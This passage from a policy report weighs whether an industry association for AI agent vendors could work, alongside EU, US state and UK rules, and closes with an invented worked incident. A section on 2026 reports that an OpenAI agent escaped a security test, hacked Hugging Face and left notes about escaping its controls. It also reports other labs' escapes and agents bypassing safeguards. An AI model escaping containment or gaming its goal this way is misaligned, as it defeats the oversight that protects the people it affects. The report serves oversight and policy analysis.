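| How they show compliance | They follow the code | They report their own measures and explain why these are adequate |
| What the Commission checks | Mainly whether they follow the code | Whether their own measures satisfy the Act |
| Requests for information and access to models | Probably fewer | Possibly more |
| Can they leave? | Yes, at any time | Not applicable |

Gardhouse and colleagues say that a company that follows the code is presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission describes the code more modestly, as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and promises companies that follow it less paperwork and more trust.

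A company that breaks the code could therefore face a penalty only if it has also broken the Act, and it can't avoid that penalty by withdrawing its signature. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's AI Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, examine models, order changes, and, in serious cases, have a model restricted or withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, almost certainly far more than it would lose by leaving a trade association.

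The AI Office has started with requests for information, and sent the first formal ones on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

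Sending questions to dozens of companies resembles the surveillance that helped in Short and Toffel's study, if someone checks the answers. In an open letter, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers have urged EU leaders to ensure that someone does. They pointed out that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to develop the ability to verify claims about matters such as test results. They also want the Commission to be ready to fine companies or remove models from the market. Wilson Sonsini notes that the AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail.

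The EU's rules cover agents unevenly. The code requires developers of the most advanced models to test what a model can do when it has tools and can take a series of actions. It also lists safeguards for agents, such as ways to identify them and monitor incidents, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that these aren't compulsory. Each company decides which measures are appropriate and justifies its choice.

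A vendor that builds on someone else's model comes under a different part of the Act. It must already make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Stricter rules apply only if its agent counts as "high-risk", for example because it helps decide who gets into a school. The EU has postponed the main ones until December 2027 or August 2028, including a requirement to design the system so that a person can supervise and stop it. An agent that only orders office supplies would probably not count as high-risk.

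It can be hard to tell which agents are high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 percent of 106 uses of AI. Enforcement is also divided. The AI Office oversees a system if one company made both the system and its underlying model, but otherwise national authorities usually do, so ChatGPT Agent and a HubSpot agent could face different regulators for the same mistake.

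### California, New York and Illinois

American states have begun to turn frontier developers' voluntary practices into legal duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by a team led by Scott Singer, explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices but gives public bodies ways to check what they say. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

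| Law | In force | Who has the main duties | Would breaking an association's code break the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Only if the developer has made the rule part of its own framework, or lies about following it |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Probably only in similar cases |
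| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Probably only in similar cases, but an auditor might notice |

SB 53 gives an association an indirect way to make its rules legally binding. A large developer has to explain how its framework takes account of national, international and widely accepted industry standards. If the developer fails to follow its own framework, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Suppose an association requires members to test, before releasing a model, whether it can break into computer networks, and OpenAI writes that rule into its framework. Even if OpenAI then left the association, skipping the test would be illegal until it changed the framework.

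But the developer decides what to write, and one that expects legal trouble may choose the vaguest wording it can, just as it might in promises to customers. The Carnegie report therefore treats the level of detail in these frameworks as one of California's most important decisions in carrying out the law. It also discusses which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort through incident reports. It concludes that California will need more people and organisations capable of testing models, and must ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

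Those people are scarce and in demand. By the time the report appeared in November, an adviser to the project worked at OpenAI, one of the report's writers worked at Anthropic, and another had joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53.

New York's law will require incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and will allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits could make it much harder for a developer to ignore its own framework, though Gujarat's experience suggests that a lot will depend on who chooses the auditors and whether anyone re-checks their work.

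None of these laws does much about ordinary agents. Salesforce and HubSpot earn far more than $500 million a year, but revenue alone doesn't make them frontier developers. In California, a company must also have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Even for OpenAI and Google, the frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, which California defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An agent that spends a customer's savings on the wrong flights would break any sensible code for agents, but the harm would be far below that threshold.

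### Congress after the November elections

A federal law became a more serious prospect in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to Uuk, surveys suggested that voters' worries about AI and data centres were part of the reason. Campaigning for a law has probably become easier, so under Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, AI companies should now have to offer more to prevent one. The six companies in the White House accord agreed to their first deadlines a month after the vote. That fits the model, but they had signed the accord before the election and might have accepted deadlines anyway.

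A law could still be years away. President Trump can veto a bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override him. The new members don't take their seats until January, and supporters of regulation want very different things.

The three serious bills that Hashim and colleagues described are about frontier models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go further by outlawing superintelligent AI and some less advanced systems and pausing the development of advanced AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Such bills would create duties directly, so a company that broke an association's code would be punished only if it also broke one of those duties. Most agent vendors would have little to fear from a rule about frontier models,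 although a ban or pause could limit which models they can build on.

A federal law could also weaken existing pressure. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws, a part that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. If Congress passed a version with a broad override, a developer might no longer have to fear California's attorney general when it ignored its own framework.

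## Designing an association for AI agent vendors

Most companies that sell AI agents fall outside the laws written for frontier developers, and no trade association inspects them. An association of their own could fill part of that gap. But the industry bodies with the best records developed in very different markets, and some of their methods would not work for AI agent vendors.

### Closer to brokers than to reactor operators

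The table compares agent vendors with the three industries for which we have the most evidence on self-regulation. Its comparisons of entry and speed are rough judgements.

| | Reactor operators | Chemical companies | Brokers | Agent vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 26 utilities around 2011 | Well over 1,000 | More than 3,000 | Unknown, but one directory lists over 600 products |
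| Ease of entry | Very hard, because a reactor costs billions and needs a federal licence | Hard, because plants are expensive | Moderate, because a firm must register and join FINRA | Easy, because a small team can build on another company's model |
| Visibility of harm | Shutdowns are obvious but corrosion isn't | Accidents are obvious but pollution needs measuring | Customers see their losses, though a fraud can stay hidden for years | Often visible only in the vendor's own records |
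| Speed of product change | Decades | Years | Months | Days |
| Who bears the damage | The owner, and the public in a major accident | The company for most accidents, neighbours for pollution | Mostly customers | Customers and strangers |

INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, relied on 26 chief executives who had to face one another every year. Several hundred agent vendors could not all meet face to face in this way, and many would never have heard of the company with the worst grade. INPO's budget was also about $3.8 million per utility, while FINRA's is at most $430,000 per brokerage. Even a fee of $430,000 would take more than 40 percent of the revenue of a start-up with $1 million in sales.

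An association would have to inspect some agents much more closely than others. It should probably sort them by what they can do rather than by the size of the vendor, because a company of five people can sell an agent with access to thousands of bank accounts. An agent that drafts emails for a person to send needs few checks, but one that moves money, deletes records or logs in to other companies' systems needs regular testing. Vendors would have a reason to understate what their agents can do, so the association would have to verify their claims.

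The last row of the table is the most worrying, because a vendor has less reason to prevent damage that someone else pays for. Contracts can make this worse. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report to the British Parliament, large AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. Those organisations often have fewer resources and are not best placed to spot the risk. An association could require a standard contract under which the vendor repays any purchase that its customer did not authorise. The vendor's losses would then better reflect the harm, though this would not help a stranger who has no contract with anyone.

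Legislators could go further. D'Souza's *New Report Explores Liability for Agentic AI* describes three options set out by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group. Victims could rely on ordinary lawsuits, companies could get immunity from lawsuits in return for adopting safeguards, or a fund could compensate victims without proof of fault. Immunity for members in good standing would make an association much more attractive to join, but it would also remove one of a vendor's main reasons to be careful and might leave victims with nothing. A compensation fund financed by all vendors resembles the arrangement that gave nuclear operators a stake in one another's safety. With 600 equal contributors, though, each would pay less than 0.2 percent of the cost of a competitor's accident, which is probably too little to make anyone inspect a competitor.

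### Model suppliers as enforcers

Unlike brokers and chemical companies, agent vendors mostly depend on a few common suppliers. Nearly all of the 30 agents Staufer and colleagues surveyed rely on the same three families of models. When a HubSpot agent works on a task, HubSpot's software sends requests to a model that OpenAI runs. If OpenAI refused those requests, the agent would stop working.

A model supplier could therefore impose a penalty that no association can impose by itself. Each supplier could reserve the right in its contracts to suspend vendors with serious unresolved findings against them. For example, it could suspend a vendor that refuses to fix an agent that the association found ignoring its spending limit. A vendor that lost its membership could then lose its whole agent business, much as certificate authorities lost theirs when web browsers stopped trusting them.

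But the suppliers also sell agents. OpenAI would be judging HubSpot while offering businesses its own tool for building agents, AgentKit. It might cut off a competitor over a small breach, or overlook a serious one at a vendor that spends a lot on its models. An association could make unjustified cutoffs less likely by investigating the breach itself and publishing its evidence before any supplier acted. Each supplier would also have to decide separately, because an agreement among all three to cut off a competitor could break competition law.

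Suspending a vendor would hurt customers who had done nothing wrong. A small firm might rely on the vendor's agent to answer support requests, for example, and those requests would go unanswered. A model supplier may also find it hard to impose a narrower penalty, because it runs the model but not the vendor's connection to a bank. A payment company could block the agent's purchases and leave everything else working, so it is probably the better enforcer for breaches that involve money.

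A suspended vendor might switch models. Nine of the 30 agents already let users choose among several suppliers. A vendor whose software works with all three could resume business the same day unless every supplier made the same decision. It could also move to an openly released model and run it on its own computers. The threat is strongest against vendors like HubSpot that rely on a single supplier.

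Staufer and colleagues point out that dependence on a few suppliers helps safety in one way, by letting evaluators concentrate on a handful of models. But while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could cut off a vendor's access to their models, nobody in the supply chain could do the same to them, because they run their own.

### When agents got out in 2026

The best-known failure of the year began at one of those suppliers. The public first heard about it in mid-July from the victim, Hugging Face, which said the attack "was driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" but did not say whose agent it was. The following week, on 21 July, OpenAI said that the agent was its own and had escaped from a security test, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

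*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the security expert Alan Woodward, who thinks the agent did what it was asked to do, and cheated. He disagreed with headlines that called it "rogue". His view suggests that an association should test agents on goals they can reach more easily by breaking a rule.

Most of the consequences so far have come from public officials. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had violated consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). In August, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve all its records of the breach, including notes the agent had left for itself on escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). California opened an investigation in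 September and served a subpoena at the start of October. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, also mentions reports that the FTC was likely to step up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told state officials it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give them details of all the incidents it knew of. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI missed obvious signs of an escape in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

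OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It said the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed escapes of their own, which gives that claim some support.

The court has not yet decided whether California's allegations are true. If they are, the penalty will depend heavily on how the court counts violations, because California wants up to $2,500 for each one. Eighty violations would cost OpenAI at most $200,000, a trivial sum for the company. If the court instead counted each of a million misled customers as a separate violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

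These incidents happened during companies' internal work, so an association that looked only at products on sale would have missed them. Victims may also struggle to identify the company responsible. In the index, seven of the 30 agents published stable identifiers that a website could check, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from. An association could require such signatures from all members fairly cheaply. An agent that had already escaped its controls might not sign its requests, but the rule would help with ordinary mistakes, which are much more common.

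### Ten gaps in British law

Four months after the Hugging Face attack, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked what would make unwilling companies deal with such problems. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), notes that agents have broken out of test environments, bypassed safeguards and accessed government systems, and lists ten gaps in the United Kingdom's arrangements for AI safety.

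An association could help with six of them. It could define which harms are unacceptable, arrange independent checks of safety claims, and ask for evidence of safety before release. It could write rules for how companies use and contain models internally, make members report incidents, and protect employees who expose wrongdoing.

The other four gaps need a law or a court to close them. The government has no statutory right to access models and no power to restrict or halt their use. Safeguards are too weak for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights. People harmed by AI lack adequate ways to hold anyone liable. An association could require its members to accept inspection or pay compensation, but a company could escape those duties by leaving.

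Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government, but it has the same weakness as a voluntary association because it depends on companies to cooperate. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praises its work but points out that it isn't a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that a company will let the institute see a new model, disclose an incident, or act when the institute thinks the model is less safe than the company does. Also, most leading developers are American or Chinese, and so beyond the reach of British law.

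The committee therefore wants developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm, among other measures, and thinks no single approach is enough. On 30 November its chair questioned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who called that day the start of "a new conversation about AI". Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, writes that the prime minister took up many of the report's principles. Until those principles are turned into legal powers, a British association that caught a dangerous vendor might have no public authority to report it to, unless the vendor had broken an existing law, such as one on fraud or data protection.

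### Nine features and how each could fail

The design below is for an association whose members sell agents that can spend money or change other people's records. The numbers are suggestions.

| Feature | Rule | Main cost | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate body | It has its own staff and budget and does no lobbying | Members pay for two organisations | The lobby group's largest members also control its budget |
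| Board without an industry majority | Vendors hold at most four of eleven seats | Outsiders need time to learn the technology | Outsiders depend on vendors' staff for information |
| Incident reports | Vendors send a first notice within 72 hours and a full report within 30 days | Staff spend time on minor incidents | Vendors say they learned of the problem late |
| Action logs | Vendors keep records of payments, deletions and approvals for a year | Stored records could leak | The log leaves out the step that went wrong |
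| Retests | Vendors retest after any material change | Releases take longer | Vendors describe a major change as minor |
| Assigned auditors | The body picks the auditor and pays from a common pool | Dues go up | There are too few good auditors to choose from |
| Published findings | The body names the vendor, the breach and the repair | Members risk lawsuits and lost sales | Findings become too vague to use |
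| Graded sanctions with appeal | Penalties rise from a warning to expulsion | Hearings need lawyers and time | Appeals drag on while the agent stays on sale |
| Referral | The body sends serious or unresolved cases to a public authority | Vendors become less candid | The authority lacks the power or the will to act |

The 72-hour reporting period should start when the first credible complaint or alarm arrives, even if nobody yet knows the cause. If it started when managers concluded that an incident had occurred, a company could delay the report by delaying that conclusion. The association would receive many false alarms, so the first notice should take minutes to write and carry no penalty.

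Logging may require the most new work. In Staufer and colleagues' survey of 30 agents, ten gave users a detailed trace of their actions, and six more gave a summary of the model's reasoning. Twelve had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. Some of those vendors may keep better records than they show to customers. A full record of a company's purchases would be valuable to a thief. The vendor could encrypt it and let the auditor see only a sample, but it should store a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log with an outside company so that nobody can change the log later without detection.

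A retest rule needs to list which changes count as material. A new model, a new tool, a higher spending limit or any change to the instructions on approval should count, but cosmetic changes, such as a new button colour, should not. When a supplier updates its model, dozens of vendors would need to retest in the same week. The association could run one set of tests on the new version for everyone, and each vendor would test only what it had added. Random assignment, flat fees and re-checks made auditors in Gujarat more honest, and they would suit these tests too. A private standard such as AIUC-1 could supply some of the tests.

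Graded sanctions depend on technology as well as rules. Suspending only an agent's ability to pay is much milder than shutting it down, but the vendor must be able to switch off payments separately. On some business platforms in the index, customers could only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, and four of the 30 products had no documented way to stop a running agent. An association should require vendors to have a separate switch for payments before it needs to use one. It could then suspend payments during an appeal and hear the case within, say, ten working days. A vendor that won its appeal would still have lost some sales, but its customers would not lose money during the appeal.

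Referral conflicts with incident reporting, because a vendor that expects its report to reach a prosecutor will be tempted to write less. The association could promise not to refer a first breach if the vendor reports it promptly, repays customers and fixes the fault, but it could not promise that the authority would never learn of the breach. It should refer any vendor that resigns during an investigation.

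### One incident in two associations

This case and its figures are invented. A vendor sells an agent that orders supplies for small businesses, and promises that the agent will ask before spending more than $200. The questions annoy customers, so the vendor changes the agent's instructions to treat approval of one order as approval of later orders from the same shop. In the next six weeks the agent makes 20,000 purchases, and 400 of them, worth $120,000 in total, needed approval but did not get it.

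Keeping the promise would have cost the vendor $1 million a year in testing and lost sales. This cost is c in the earlier model, where a vendor complies if c is no more than the chance of detection times the penalty (p × s).

In the weak association, members get lobbying and a badge that few customers look for, so V, the value of membership, is $0.5 million. Nobody tests the new instructions. Forty customers complain, and the vendor refunds them without telling the association. The chance that one of them also writes to the association is 5 percent. An auditor chosen by the vendor reads the written policy, in which the vendor still promises to ask before payments above $200, and has about a 5 percent chance of noticing the problem. If the association finds out, it sends a private warning that costs the vendor $50,000 in managers' time. Later a newspaper hears about the payments, and the badge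 loses more than half its value for every member.

The strong association has several large customers that buy only from its members, so V starts at $3 million. The vendor fails to report its change, but the association makes unannounced test purchases that have a 30 percent chance of exposing it. There is another 30 percent chance that a customer uses the complaints address printed next to the badge. Finally, an assigned auditor picks 25 purchases at random from the payment company's records and looks for each approval in the vendor's log. Since 2 percent of the purchases lacked a necessary approval, the auditor has about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.98²⁵) of finding at least one. If these chances are independent, the association catches the vendor about 71 percent of the time even if the vendor stays silent:

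1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.706

The association fines the vendor $0.5 million. The vendor could avoid the fine by resigning, but it would lose a membership worth $3 million. Publishing the finding costs the vendor another $1 million in sales and leads more customers to trust the badge and ask for it. The association also refers the case to a public authority, which has a one-in-five chance of imposing a $5 million penalty, or $1 million on average.

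The table shows the running totals, with s and V in millions of dollars. It leaves out the sales lost through the newspaper story, which the vendor could suffer in either association.

| Stage | Weak: p | Weak: s | Weak: V | Strong: p | Strong: s | Strong: V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor joins | 0% | 0 | 0.5 | 0% | 0 | 3 |
| Vendor changes the instructions | 0% | 0 | 0.5 | 30% | 0 | 3 |
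| Customers complain | 5% | 0 | 0.5 | 51% | 0 | 3 |
| Auditor visits | 10% | 0 | 0.5 | 71% | 0 | 3 |
| Association decides | 10% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 71% | 0.5 | 3 |
| News gets out | 10% | 0.05 | 0.2 | 71% | 1.5 | 4 |
| Public authority gets the case, if referred | 10% | 0.05 | 0.2 | 71% | 2.5 | 4 |

A vendor in the weak association saves $1 million by breaking its promise and risks an average loss of $5,000. In the strong association it risks almost $1.8 million, so it keeps the promise. Tougher penalties alone would not be enough to fix the weak association, because a $2.5 million penalty with a 10 percent chance of detection costs the vendor $250,000 on average. Better detection alone would do even less, because a private warning with a 71 percent chance of detection costs it about $35,000 on average.

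The public authority matters most when customers begin to complain. Suppose a vendor that reports promptly pays a smaller fine, loses fewer sales and avoids referral to the authority, for a total cost of $1 million. If it stays silent, there is a 58 percent chance that a customer or the auditor will expose it. Silence then costs an average of $1.45 million if the association can refer the case, but only $0.87 million if it cannot, so the vendor reports only when referral is possible.

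A larger audit could change that decision without any help from the government. If the auditor checked 100 purchases instead of 25, the chance of finding an unauthorised one would rise from 40 to 87 percent, and silence would cost about $1.36 million even without referral. Checking the extra 75 purchases might take an auditor a few days, so this is one of the cheapest improvements available.

It would not work on every vendor. A vendor selling to consumers who never look for the badge might value its membership at only $0.5 million. When the auditor asked for the approvals, that vendor could resign, refuse to hand over its log and keep selling the agent. The association could publish the refusal, but only a public authority could make the vendor produce the records.
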